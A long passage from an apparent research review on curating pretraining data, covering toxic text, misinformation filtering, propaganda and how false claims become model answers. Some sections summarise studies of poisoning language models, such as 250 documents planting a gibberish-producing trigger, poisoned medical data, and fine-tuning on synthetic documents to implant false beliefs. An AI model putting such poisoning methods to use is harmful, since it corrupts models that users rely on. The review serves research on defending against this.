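Olmo-1B is tiny by current standards, and its training text was a small fraction of the 5.9 trillion tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3. The effect of scale depends on whether a model needs a certain share of abusive text or a certain amount. Merullo and colleagues found thresholds in the number of examples, with a lower threshold for the larger Olmo model. If the same is true of abusive text, ordinary web text may already supply enough. At the rate of 0.2% that Meta found for Llama 2, 5.9 trillion tokens would include about 12 billion toxic ones, over five times the amount of 4chan text in the best Harvard model. A large developer could then include enough abusive text by filtering less, without adding 4chan posts.

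The experiment also doesn't control for the kind or amount of text. 4chan posts are informal conversations, which are relatively rare in C4, and the 4chan models trained on more text overall. Comparing them with a model trained on C4 plus 10% polite forum posts would show whether the abuse itself made the difference.

Perspective scored all the output, and the paper reports no human ratings of it, so a steered model could score well by expressing contempt in politer words or by writing poor text that contains few insults. The probes do not have this weakness, because their labels came from people. Poor text is a particular concern under strong steering, because perplexity rose. It also affects the team's test with an automated search for adversarial prompts. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts for the 4chan model and 46% for the C4 model, a difference small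 enough to be chance.

The post-training in this experiment also did not much resemble a large developer's. DPO lowered the C4 model's score on RealToxicityPrompts only from 31.2 to 29.7, probably because the training pairs were about general helpfulness. Meta's safety training, by contrast, brought the largest Llama 2 model's toxic output on ToxiGen close to zero. After training that thorough, a better representation of abuse could hardly lower toxic output further. It might still make the result more durable or reduce the number of safety examples needed, as Meta's remark suggests.

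### Refusals, bias and other traits

The closest evidence on durability concerns a different trait, refusing harmful requests. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model and trained each on another 500 million tokens of one kind of text. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got harmful scenarios with unsafe draft replies and critiques of those replies. All six then went through the same fine-tuning and DPO.

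After fine-tuning, these two copies refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO on general helpfulness pairs then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy, but by only 24.0 points in the copy trained on the harmful scenarios. The other four kinds of text, including writing about how AI models should behave, gave little or no protection. The harmful scenarios had to come last to have this effect, and it nearly vanished when they made up only a few hundredths of a percent of the earlier training. Because the unsafe drafts came with critiques, we can't tell from this experiment whether the drafts would have helped on their own.

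*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, using models with 1.7 billion weights trained on 600 billion tokens. Under ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the most likely to continue harmful prompts. The other models were trained on harmful pages rewritten to explain the danger, along with examples of refusals, so the safe-only model lacked both the refusals and the harmful subject matter. The comparison supports teaching a model about harm, but rewritten text may do that as well as raw abuse, or better.

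*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports one limited test in which removing the toxic 3.39% of sentences from a small corpus significantly reduced social bias and slightly lowered performance. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences lowered performance as much but did not reduce bias as much, so the toxic content itself contributed to the bias. This is consistent with the Harvard result, because these models had no post-training, and the Harvard base models also behaved better without 4chan text.

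None of these studies repeats the Harvard experiment on a larger model, adding raw abuse to the training text in steps and then trying to suppress abuse in the model's output. The result also may not extend to suppressing knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering out text about biological threats, speculates that exposure can help a model resist tendencies such as toxicity, which don't require precise knowledge, but that filtering is the better approach when the aim is to keep a model from knowing something.

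## Why misinformation is hard to find and remove from a large corpus

Abusive text usually contains wording that a classifier can learn to recognise, but a false statement can be worded just like a true one. Changing "The capital of France is Paris" to "The capital of France is Copenhagen" leaves the grammar, tone and reading level the same. To find false statements, a developer therefore has to check billions of pages against outside information and trust the source of that information.

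### Why the page itself gives so little away

The Copenhagen example comes from *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* by Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), who expect a model that sees it often enough to learn the wrong capital. An error can be even smaller than a word. A quality filter would give almost the same score to a correct health page and one that lists the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for adults as 40 grams instead of 4. Similarly, Gururangan and colleagues found that their rebuilt GPT-3 filter did not separate reliable news outlets from unreliable ones.

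A page that debunks a false claim shares most of its vocabulary with pages that promote it, and pages that discuss false claims without promoting them are common. The GPT-4o prompt in *Towards Safer Pretraining* includes health disinformation, conspiracy theories, pseudoscience and political radicalisation under ideological harm. In Common Crawl, 0.2% of pages promoted such material and 0.7% only discussed it, compared with 0.5% and 1.6% in C4, and 0.6% and 2.1% in FineWeb. A filter that selected pages by topic would therefore remove three or more useful pages for every harmful one.

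Many documents also mix true and false claims. Suppose a page about garlic has 29 correct sentences on growing and cooking it and one that recommends it as a cure for pneumonia. A filter that works on whole pages has to either remove all 30 sentences or keep the false one. Removing single sentences would solve this, but it can damage other pages. If one person in a forum thread repeats a myth and another corrects it, the correction makes little sense without the myth.

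Finally, accepted facts change. In 2000, American paediatricians advised parents not to give peanuts to children at high risk of allergies until the age of three. Since 2017, US guidelines have recommended introducing peanut to high-risk infants in their first year, because early exposure helps prevent the allergy. A parenting page from 2003 may repeat the older advice in good faith, and no reference work of the time would have contradicted it. A developer who removes pages that contradict current guidelines will remove the error, but also honest records of what doctors used to believe.

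### What the detectors can check

Ratings of websites are the easiest to apply, because the developer only has to match web addresses, but they can cover only a small share of a corpus. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, used State Media Monitor, a database that grades state and public media by funding, governance and editorial control, and matched its outlets to 1,183 web addresses. In 2025, these outlets supplied 0.19% of the pages in English FineWeb, so the list gives no information about the other 99.8%. The database also grades outlets on control rather than accuracy.

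Fact-check databases hold verdicts on single claims, so they can help with pages that repeat a claim someone has already checked. But people have to research each entry, and they mostly choose claims that have already spread widely. An obscure mistake on a gardening site will probably never get an entry. The developer also needs software that recognises a claim in different wording. *Towards Safer Pretraining* describes the usual automatic approach as identifying the claim, extracting its context and then verifying it. If each of these three steps worked 90% of the time, with independent errors, all three would succeed for about 73% of claims.

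A knowledge graph stores facts as links between pairs of things, for example "metformin treats type 2 diabetes". Software extracts the links stated in a text and looks them up in the graph. If a link is missing, the claim may be false or just too new for the graph. *Data poisoning a threat to medical LLMs* recommends biomedical graphs for verifying what a model writes. According to *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, the check that Alber, Yang and colleagues proposed in a 2025 study of medical misinformation could catch about 90% of harmful content. But that figure is for model output, in a field with unusually thorough graphs, and politics and history have nothing comparable.

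A language model can, in principle, judge a page on any subject. On the labelled test pages from *Towards Safer Pretraining*, GPT-4o had 80% precision and 57% recall for ideological harm, so it missed more than two-fifths of the harmful pages. HarmFormer, a smaller classifier, had 64% precision and 57% recall when measured against GPT-4o's labels. Both often misclassified pages that report something harmful as pages that promote it. Because the category mixes misinformation with bias and radicalisation, these figures give only a rough idea of how well a model would find false claims. A model can also fail to flag a popular misconception because it was trained on text from the same web.

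| Detector | Unit judged | Coverage | Main cost | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site ratings | Whole website | Rated publishers only | Human review of each publisher; matching is almost free | None for truth, since this list grades control |
| Fact-check database | Single claim | Claims that someone has already checked | Human research, plus software to match wordings | No figure in these studies |
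| Knowledge graph | Link between two things | Fields with a good graph, such as medicine | Expert work on the graph, plus software to extract claims | Catches about 90% of harmful medical content |
| Language model as judge | Page or passage | Any subject the model knows | Most computation per page | 80% precision and 57% recall for ideological harm |

A developer could combine site ratings with a language model, for instance by using the ratings to choose which pages the model checks. This would save a lot of computation but miss errors on sites that nobody has rated.

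### A good judge and a billion documents

Even a judge that rarely makes mistakes will make many on a corpus this large. Suppose 1% of a billion documents are misleading, and the judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will miss 1 million misleading documents and wrongly flag 49.5 million others.

| | Misleading documents | Sound documents |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 10 million | 990 million |
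| Removed | 9 million | 49.5 million |
| Left | 1 million | 940.5 million |

About 85% of the 58.5 million documents that the judge removes are sound. Sound documents outnumber misleading ones by 99 to 1, so the judge removes more sound documents than misleading ones, even though it catches most of the misleading ones and wrongly removes only a small share of the sound ones.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what the developer cares about. Filtering cuts the share of misleading documents from 1% to about 0.11% and removes only 5% of the sound text. But the judge's mistakes would probably concentrate in debunkings, news reports about hoaxes and histories of discredited ideas, which are the pages a model most needs in order to recognise a falsehood. If the mistakes were random, a developer with plenty of text would hardly notice the loss.

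A second judge could reduce the loss of sound documents. If it had the same error rates, made its mistakes independently, and the developer removed only what both judges flagged, that loss would drop from 49.5 million to about 2.5 million. The filter would then remove 8.1 million misleading documents and leave 1.9 million. In practice, if one language model mistakes a debunking for misinformation, another is likely to do the same, so the reduction would be smaller.

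The judge in the example also catches far more than GPT-4o did. The test had 491 pages, 50 of which promoted ideological harm. Judging from its scores, GPT-4o correctly flagged about 28 of the 50 and wrongly flagged about 7 of the other 441, a false-alarm rate of 1.6%. At those rates, it would remove 5.7 million of the 10 million misleading documents and leave 4.3 million, while also removing 16 million sound ones. The 16 million is probably too high, because the researchers picked many of the test pages for their sensitive subjects and most of the web is easier to judge. That gives less reason to doubt the 4.3 million.

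### How much false text there is

The 1% in the example is an assumption, and few researchers have tried to measure the real figure. Mohri and colleagues made a brief attempt. They took questions from four subjects in MMLU, searched Common Crawl for documents containing keywords from each question, and had GPT-5 mini decide whether each document supported the correct answer, refuted it or did neither. These are the average numbers of documents per question:

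| Subject | Support the answer | Refute it | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 20.72 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 27.55 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 24.47 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 25.53 |

Supporting documents outnumbered refuting ones in every subject, with the lowest ratio, about 12 to 1, in medical genetics. Mohri and colleagues take this as a sign that actively harmful text is rare in Common Crawl, which fits their larger argument that big models with enough computing power do best without any filter.

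The result is encouraging for exam questions, but these cover only a narrow part of what people mean by misinformation. The researchers chose subjects with rare keywords because those are easy to search for. The questions also have settled answers, and few people have a motive to dispute a fact such as the number of moons of Mars. Questions about vaccines, elections or wars could give very different ratios. The documents all date from before 2023, so they include little AI-generated text. The paper gives no error rate for GPT-5 mini, which judged the documents. If it missed as much as GPT-4o did on ideological harm, refuting documents are more common than the paper reports. Mohri and colleagues accept that a model trained on unfiltered text may learn some inaccuracies in rare cases.

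Their theoretical work helps explain why the ratio matters. Suppose that a fraction p of the documents relevant to a question give the right answer, and that a model gives the right answer with probability p. A filter keeps a fraction a of the right documents and a fraction b of the wrong ones. The new probability is

p′ = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The filter therefore helps if a is greater than b, meaning that it keeps right documents at a higher rate than wrong ones. The judge from the worked example has a = 0.95 and b = 0.10. It would raise the probability from p = 0.92, roughly the figure for medical genetics, to 0.99. The gain would be much larger for a popular myth, from p = 0.5 to 0.90.

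Filters are also most likely to make mistakes on popular myths, because a debunking may state the myth more plainly than a page that promotes it by insinuation. If a corpus held equal numbers of debunkings and promoting pages, and a model answered in proportion to them, its probability of a right answer would be 0.5. A filter that kept 10% of the debunkings and 30% of the promoting pages would lower that to 0.25. A filter that judged only by topic and kept 10% of both would leave it at 0.5, but would remove nine-tenths of the material the model could have learned from on the subject. Real models do not simply count documents, but the calculation shows why a filter's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its effect on any one claim.

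### How little false text can matter

Two studies of deliberate tampering suggest that the damage from false text may not be proportional to its share of the corpus, so a low average share is not necessarily reassuring. In one, Alber, Yang and colleagues added false medical information to a popular training dataset. According to a US government agency's summary of the study, AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), even a small amount could produce models that endanger patients. NYU Langone Health, where some of the researchers work, puts the amount at 0.001% of the training data.

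In a corpus the size of the one used to pretrain Olmo 3, 0.001% would be about 59 million tokens. The judge in the worked example leaves about a hundred times that share of misleading documents in place. The two shares are only roughly comparable, because leftover errors from the open web would be spread over every subject, while the added text was all about medicine.

The number of malicious documents in a corpus may be a better measure of the risk than their percentage. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights and found that 250 malicious documents were enough to tamper with each one, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest models'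 tokens and 0.00016% of the largest models'.

The models that Souly and colleagues tampered with produced gibberish when a certain phrase appeared and otherwise behaved normally. The researchers did not test whether 250 web pages can make a model believe a false claim. Their trigger phrase had no other meaning in the clean text, whereas thousands of accurate pages contradict a false claim about vaccines. A related form of tampering weakened when the researchers continued training on clean text, and they did not test whether any of the tampering would survive realistic post-training.

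Filtering could also stop the attack, because the threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents. A filter that caught 90% of 250 poisoned documents would leave 25, well below the 100 that failed. But an attacker could add more than 250, and documents full of gibberish are much easier to spot than a fluent page that gives a wrong dose.

### Who decides what is false

Every detector relies on somebody's judgement, whether that of a rating agency, a fact-checker or the company that trained the model doing the judging. In June 2025 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote on X that xAI would use its Grok model to rewrite the whole corpus of human knowledge, adding what was missing and deleting errors, and would then retrain on the result. Critics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, compared this to the rewriting of history in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and accused Musk of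 wanting a model that agreed with him.

Musk was right that web text contains errors, and other developers already rewrite parts of their training data. The worry is that one company's model would settle disputed questions for the entire corpus. If Grok was wrong about a subject, its rewrite could put the same error into every document on that subject and delete the disagreement that might have exposed it. An ordinary filter can also bias a corpus, but it doesn't change the text of the documents it keeps.

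Relying on outside bodies to rate sources spreads the responsibility but doesn't remove the problem, because the ratings can change. In 2025, State Media Monitor moved the U.S. Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe, from its independent category to its controlled one. As a result, Li and colleagues class 58.3% of the American state media pages in their English data as controlled. Under the previous year's ratings, they would have classed all of them as independent. A developer who removed controlled outlets would have kept a 2015 Voice of America article under the old ratings but dropped it under the new ones.

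Removing state media would also shrink the text in some languages far more than in others. State outlets supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, the multilingual version of the corpus, and 58.5% of those pages come from controlled outlets. Removing the controlled outlets would delete about a tenth of all the Uyghur text. In Belarusian, where state media supply 7.8% of pages, it would delete nearly 5%. In English, the controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the recent part of this rise to publishers blocking web crawlers, which independent outlets did much more often. Publishers' decisions can therefore change the mix of sources in a corpus before the developer filters anything.

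*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for 34 European languages whose developers filtered out propaganda anyway. The team removed domains under EU sanctions, along with sites from public and custom lists of disinformation sources. It says the sanctions left it no choice. For Russian text, it also filtered by topic. Russian law punishes public opposition to the war in Ukraine with up to 15 years in prison and restricts what people may say about gay rights, so the team argues that Russian web pages on these subjects reflect censorship more than public opinion.

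This is a better argument than declaring one side false, because it concerns how the text was produced. Text written where only one opinion is legal gives a misleading picture even if every sentence is sincere. But the team admits that its stricter rules may have removed social and cultural nuance found in Russian forums. It reports no evaluation of political bias, so readers can't tell from the paper whether the model became more balanced or took on a different slant.

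### Training data or search results?

The domains that the TildeOpen team removed included those of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that the French agency VIGINUM exposed in 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* cites estimates that the network published over 3.6 million articles that year, apparently to get them into AI training data rather than to attract human readers. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming", and its effectiveness is disputed.

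In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims that, according to Lawfare, the Pravda network had helped to spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran a small test for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* and found little evidence of grooming. They write in an Al Jazeera opinion piece about the study, *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, that chatbots made false claims in 5% of answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8%, mostly to debunk them. Those references clustered around questions that mainstream outlets had hardly covered. The researchers blame "data voids", subjects on which a chatbot finds little except propaganda.

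The two percentages measure different things. NewsGuard's figure covers only questions about the network's own claims, so it should be higher than the rate for a broader set of questions. Riddle argues that the findings are compatible, since propaganda does best on obscure topics. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) likewise describes data voids as something hostile states may deliberately target, so a gap in coverage can arise innocently and still be exploited by a campaign.

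How the claims reach the chatbot matters more for data curation. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question and base their answer on the pages they find. Removing a Pravda article from the training corpus does nothing to stop a chatbot from finding it this way. When Li and colleagues supplied models with a country's state media during questions about disputed territory, the answers moved towards that country's claims. English-language articles aimed at foreigners had the strongest effect.

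There is also evidence that propaganda influences models through their training data, though it concerns state media in general and not the Pravda network. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found state-coordinated media in open training corpora. According to Li and colleagues' summary of the work, further training on Chinese state-coordinated text made models more favourable to the Chinese government. The audits of commercial models date from 2023 and 2024, so Messing, one of the researchers, later tested newer models. Given the first half of a phrase from state media, they completed it much more often than the older models had. This suggests that they had memorised more of the text, but a model that can complete a slogan won't necessarily support its message in other answers.

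TildeOpen's developers could have tested the effect of filtering directly by training a second copy with the Pravda sites left in and asking both copies, without search access, about the network's claims. They considered experiments of this kind too expensive and trained only the filtered version.

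## How false statements in training text turn into false answers

A chatbot that says people use only 10% of their brains is probably repeating a myth from its training text. A developer might prevent this error by removing the false pages or adding enough true ones to outweigh them. But a chatbot can also give the wrong birthday for a little-known chemist when every page in its training text is correct. A misinformation filter cannot prevent this kind of error, and may make it more common if it removes sound pages along with misleading ones.

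### Copied myths

The best-known test of whether models repeat common misconceptions is TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021. It has 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of such a misconception. The best model they tested answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models generally did worst. This makes sense if models imitate their training text, since larger models predict that text better, including its popular myths.

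Post-training has weakened this pattern. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which post-training made models repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The problem remains in small models. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues measured accuracies of 35% to 45% for four open assistants from 2023 and 2024 in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025). These figures are hard to compare with the 58% from 2021, because researchers can run the test with free answers or as multiple choice. The questions have also been public for years, so a recent model may score well because it has seen the answers.

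### Which of two conflicting claims a model repeats

Web text contradicts itself, and the simplest way for a model to resolve a contradiction is to favour the more frequent claim. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on statements about 52 facts, written in styles ranging from forum post to encyclopedia. A fixed share of the statements was false, such as one naming the tiger instead of the cheetah as the fastest animal.

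| Share of false statements in the added text | Share of false answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

Typically, 25% to 35% of the answers matched neither version. If we exclude those, using 30% as the typical figure, roughly 7–13%, 39–47% and 79–91% of the remaining answers were false. The models therefore roughly reproduced the proportions in the text, as Mohri and colleagues assume in their calculation about filters. But the added text contained only these facts, so the exposure was far more concentrated than in an ordinary corpus.

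A popular myth can do more damage than the same number of unrelated mistakes. Suppose 50 pages give the correct year for a treaty and 50 others give wrong years, all different. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct year a probability of 0.5 and each wrong year 0.01. If it picks the most likely year, it will answer correctly even though half of the pages were wrong. If the 50 wrong pages all give the same year, both years get a probability of 0.5.

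In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training favours correct answers more than their frequency in the text would predict. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. The main measure adds up the probabilities of all the possible wrong solutions, so a model that only copied frequencies would give the correct one 50%. The largest model in this test, with 86 million weights, gave the correct solution 59% when the errors were random. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, it gave the correct solution between 43.5% and 48.8%, and most of the shortfall below 50% arose because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter.

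The more common measure compares the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time. It gave 87% for the same model and random errors, and Krestnikov withdrew an earlier conclusion that had relied on it. Krestnikov also found one false rule that the models did disfavour, but could not explain why. The study gives developers little reason to expect training to weed out a falsehood that many pages state in the same way.

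Models also respond to cues about where a claim comes from. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of each, for instance five in the style of a newspaper and five in the style of a novel. After fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on both, they checked which version of each detail the model assigned a higher probability. The model favoured the newspaper version in 63.9% of comparisons with novels and 60.7% of comparisons with social media posts. It favoured correctly spelled text over misspelled text in 59.5% of comparisons. It still favoured newspapers over novels when the test sentences were written in the style of a novel.

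To find out why models prefer some sources over others, Li and colleagues attributed claims to two groups of made-up newspapers. In part of the training data, other text mostly supported one group's claims. The model then favoured that group when the two made new conflicting claims, but it showed almost no preference when both groups had equal support. The model had learned which sources agree with the rest of the corpus, and these are the accurate ones only if the rest of the corpus is mostly right.

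Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a source's past accuracy affects how much a model learns from its later claims. They gave famous people random aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra, and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion weights on definitions of the aliases and on questions and answers about them. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags, one used only for definitions that agreed with the answers and the other only for definitions that did not.

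The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, without any questions. The model later answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition had the reliable tag. Nothing in the second round of training rewarded this difference, so the first round had changed how the model learned. The effect was small and first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion weights. The model also partly absorbed the unreliable definitions in the first round, even though relying on them could only lead to wrong answers. If the same happens in pretraining, a model that reads a lot of unreliable text may learn to discount it, but will still absorb some of the content.

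### What a model keeps from a false story

A false story usually contains more than one claim, and a model may learn only some of them. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, police in New South Wales took legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts falsely said that the police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained a Qwen3.5 model on text in which 100 passages from the false posts made up 1.76% of the tokens. They trained other copies of the model with corrected versions of the posts or neutral text in place of those passages.

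The researchers then gave each copy 12 requests for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, 10 of which did not mention arson. Each condition had three training runs and so produced 36 answers. The claim that people had been arrested for arson appeared in 15 answers from the models trained on the false posts, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after the neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 contained the number 183. Others contained 133, 13 or 18, so an evaluator who searched for the original number would have missed more than half of the false answers.

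Tian and Rizoiu also wrote passages that varied the number and the wording separately. When the passages said "arrests for arson", 58% of answers claimed arrests, even though the passages gave the correct number, 24. When the passages described charges instead, no answer claimed arrests, even if the number was wrong. A fact-checking filter that only compared figures would have let through the wording that caused the false claim.

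Later training on true text does not always correct false answers. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capitals, such as Berlin for France. After more training on text that left out the affected countries, the number of prompts that led to a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals restored correct direct answers, and the models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons.

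The researchers also tested the corrected models in a game. A simple program tried to pick a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to yes-or-no questions about groups of those cities. It picked correctly 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected by chance. With models that had received the same correction but had never seen the false capitals, it picked correctly 88.4% of the time. The 10.8% result comes from three runs in which false statements had replaced the true ones. When the researchers had added false statements alongside the true ones, the program still picked correctly 82.7% of the time after correction. The result is a reason to remove concentrated falsehoods before training instead of relying on corrections afterwards, but it is not strong evidence about false claims scattered through a mostly accurate corpus.

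### Why error-free text still leads to errors

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would lead to false statements even if every document in the corpus were true. Their proof connects generating statements with the easier task of judging whether they are valid. It divides all plausible statements of some kind into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. In the Is-It-Valid problem, a classifier assigns each statement to V or E. Half of the test statements come from the training distribution, which contains no errors, and the other half are drawn at random from E.

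Any language model can act as this classifier. It calls a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let err_iiv be the share of test statements that it misjudges, and err the probability that a statement it generates is false. Then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the difference between how often statements above the threshold occur in the training distribution and how often the model generates them.

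The inequality follows from the two ways the classifier can fail. If it accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E| and generates it at least that often. If it rejects valid statements, the model gives each of them a probability at or below the threshold of 1/|E|. Suppose such statements make up 10% of the training distribution. A calibrated model also generates statements at or below the threshold 10% of the time. Valid statements can make up at most |V|/|E| of everything the model generates in this range, because there are |V| valid statements in total and each one in the range has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the 10% must be errors. The inequality has a factor of 2 because each kind of failure affects only half of the test.

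Birthdays are a good example because nothing else about a person reveals the date. Suppose a model knows the birthdays of 80% of the people it might write about, and spreads its guesses evenly over 365 days for the other 20%. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. For the unknown people, every date has a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold, so the classifier rejects them all, including the correct one. Half of the cases are valid, so rejecting the correct dates for 20% of the people misclassifies 10% of all cases. The model is calibrated, so its error rate must be at least 2 × 10% − 1/364, or about 19.7%. The true rate is 19.9%, because a random guess is right once in 365 times on average.

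### Facts that occur once

A developer cannot easily count the facts a model has no way of knowing. Kalai and colleagues estimate the share of such facts with a method from Alan Turing, in which the share of observations that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. Suppose a corpus mentions birthdays 1,000 times. Forty celebrities have 20 mentions each, and 200 other people have one each. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%, so roughly 20% of further mentions would concern people who are not in the corpus. A base model that answers with a date for those people will nearly always be wrong, so its expected error rate on birthdays is at least about 20%, even if it has memorised all 200 birthdays it saw once.

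The exact guarantee is weaker, because small samples are unreliable. With N training examples, the error rate is, with 99% probability, at least

singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and a calibrated model, this gives about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. For 1,000 examples, the bound is below zero and guarantees nothing. The theorem extends the one in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, to cover prompts and answers such as "I don't know".

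The hypothetical judge described earlier removed 5% of the sound documents along with most of the misleading ones. If its mistakes were random, 5% of the facts that appear in only one document would disappear from the corpus, and 9.5% of the facts that appear in two would be left with a single mention. Filtering this way might therefore reduce copied myths but increase invented details about obscure people.

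### Assumptions and limits of the argument

The result about single mentions applies to facts without a pattern, unlike sums such as 317 + 205 = 522, which a model can work out without having seen them. The general inequality is useless for yes-or-no questions, where |V|/|E| is 1, though Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple choice. They assume that the training text has no errors and that each fact can be written in only one way, but expect error rates to be higher without these assumptions.

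Calibration is the assumption that matters most. Pretraining tends to produce it, because a model that is miscalibrated at the threshold could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. Post-training has no such tendency, and GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning but less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues say hallucination is inevitable only for base models, not for all language models as some researchers argue. Their counterexample is a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know".

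*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies an idealised setting in which an algorithm succeeds if it makes no more errors after some finite time. Earlier work had shown that this is possible for every countable collection of languages. That result is more optimistic than the one above, but the two don't conflict, because an algorithm in this setting doesn't have to match how often each statement occurs in the training text.

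Hallucinations could become rare in finished assistants, and Kalai and colleagues think they persist mainly because of how developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain. They propose telling the model that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses, say, 9. At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is then 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, which is lower than the 0 for "I don't know".

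### When a false claim becomes part of a model's knowledge

A model can repeat a false sentence without using it for anything else. To test for something closer to belief, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, checked whether a model applies a false claim in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally in the same way as true statements. For each claim, they had a language model write documents, such as news articles and textbooks, as if the claim were true. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

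One false claim in the training text was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model trained on this claim used the higher temperature in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. Most of the 24 false claims tested also survived a four-turn debate in which another model pointed out contradictions. Telling a similarly trained reasoning model to think for longer made almost no difference.

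The method worked less well on claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text. Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on a smaller model's activations to separate the implanted falsehoods from true statements. Plausible claims about recent events were the hardest to detect, and the probes failed on most of them. Propaganda that fills a data void has a similar advantage, because little text contradicts it. But few false claims on the web are repeated consistently across tens of thousands of documents, so the experiment is a better guide to coordinated campaigns than to ordinary mistakes.

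### Does it help to mark a claim as false?

If a developer marks a false claim as false instead of removing it from the corpus, the model still learns to predict the words of the claim, because the pretraining loss covers them as well as the marker. For example, if a document reads "The following is false: the Moon landing was faked", the model learns to predict each word of the second half. It has to learn separately that the first half changes what the second half means.

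The unreliable tag in the study by Krasheninnikov and colleagues worked like a marker of this kind, and it reduced absorption without preventing it. When Slocum and colleagues warned a model after fine-tuning that it had just been trained on something false, and told it to answer from first principles, its agreement with the implanted claims fell only slightly. With the corrected bushfire posts, the model gave 3 false answers out of 36 instead of 15, but those posts supplied the true account rather than only labelling the false one.

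Raza and colleagues collected 1,611 claims that fact-checkers had found false, labelled each as false, and trained four open assistants to reject or correct them. These examples made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, and the rest was ordinary questions and answers. On 200 false claims not seen in training, the average rejection rate rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. Average accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. After training on health claims alone, the models rejected 84% of new health claims and 65% of claims about politics and science, so they had learned more than the specific claims in their training data.

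The rejection test included only false claims, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The researchers mention the risk of refusing legitimate questions but leave it for later work. They also compared the trained models with the original assistants rather than with copies trained on the ordinary questions alone, so it is hard to say how much the false claims contributed.

### Correcting a user who believes a myth

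Suppose a user asks how to train the 90% of the brain that people don't use. A good answer explains why the premise is false, preferably without making the user feel stupid. A corpus of correct neuroscience contains the relevant facts but may never mention the myth. Debunking pages and forum replies contain the best examples of correcting it, but misinformation filters are likely to remove them by mistake.

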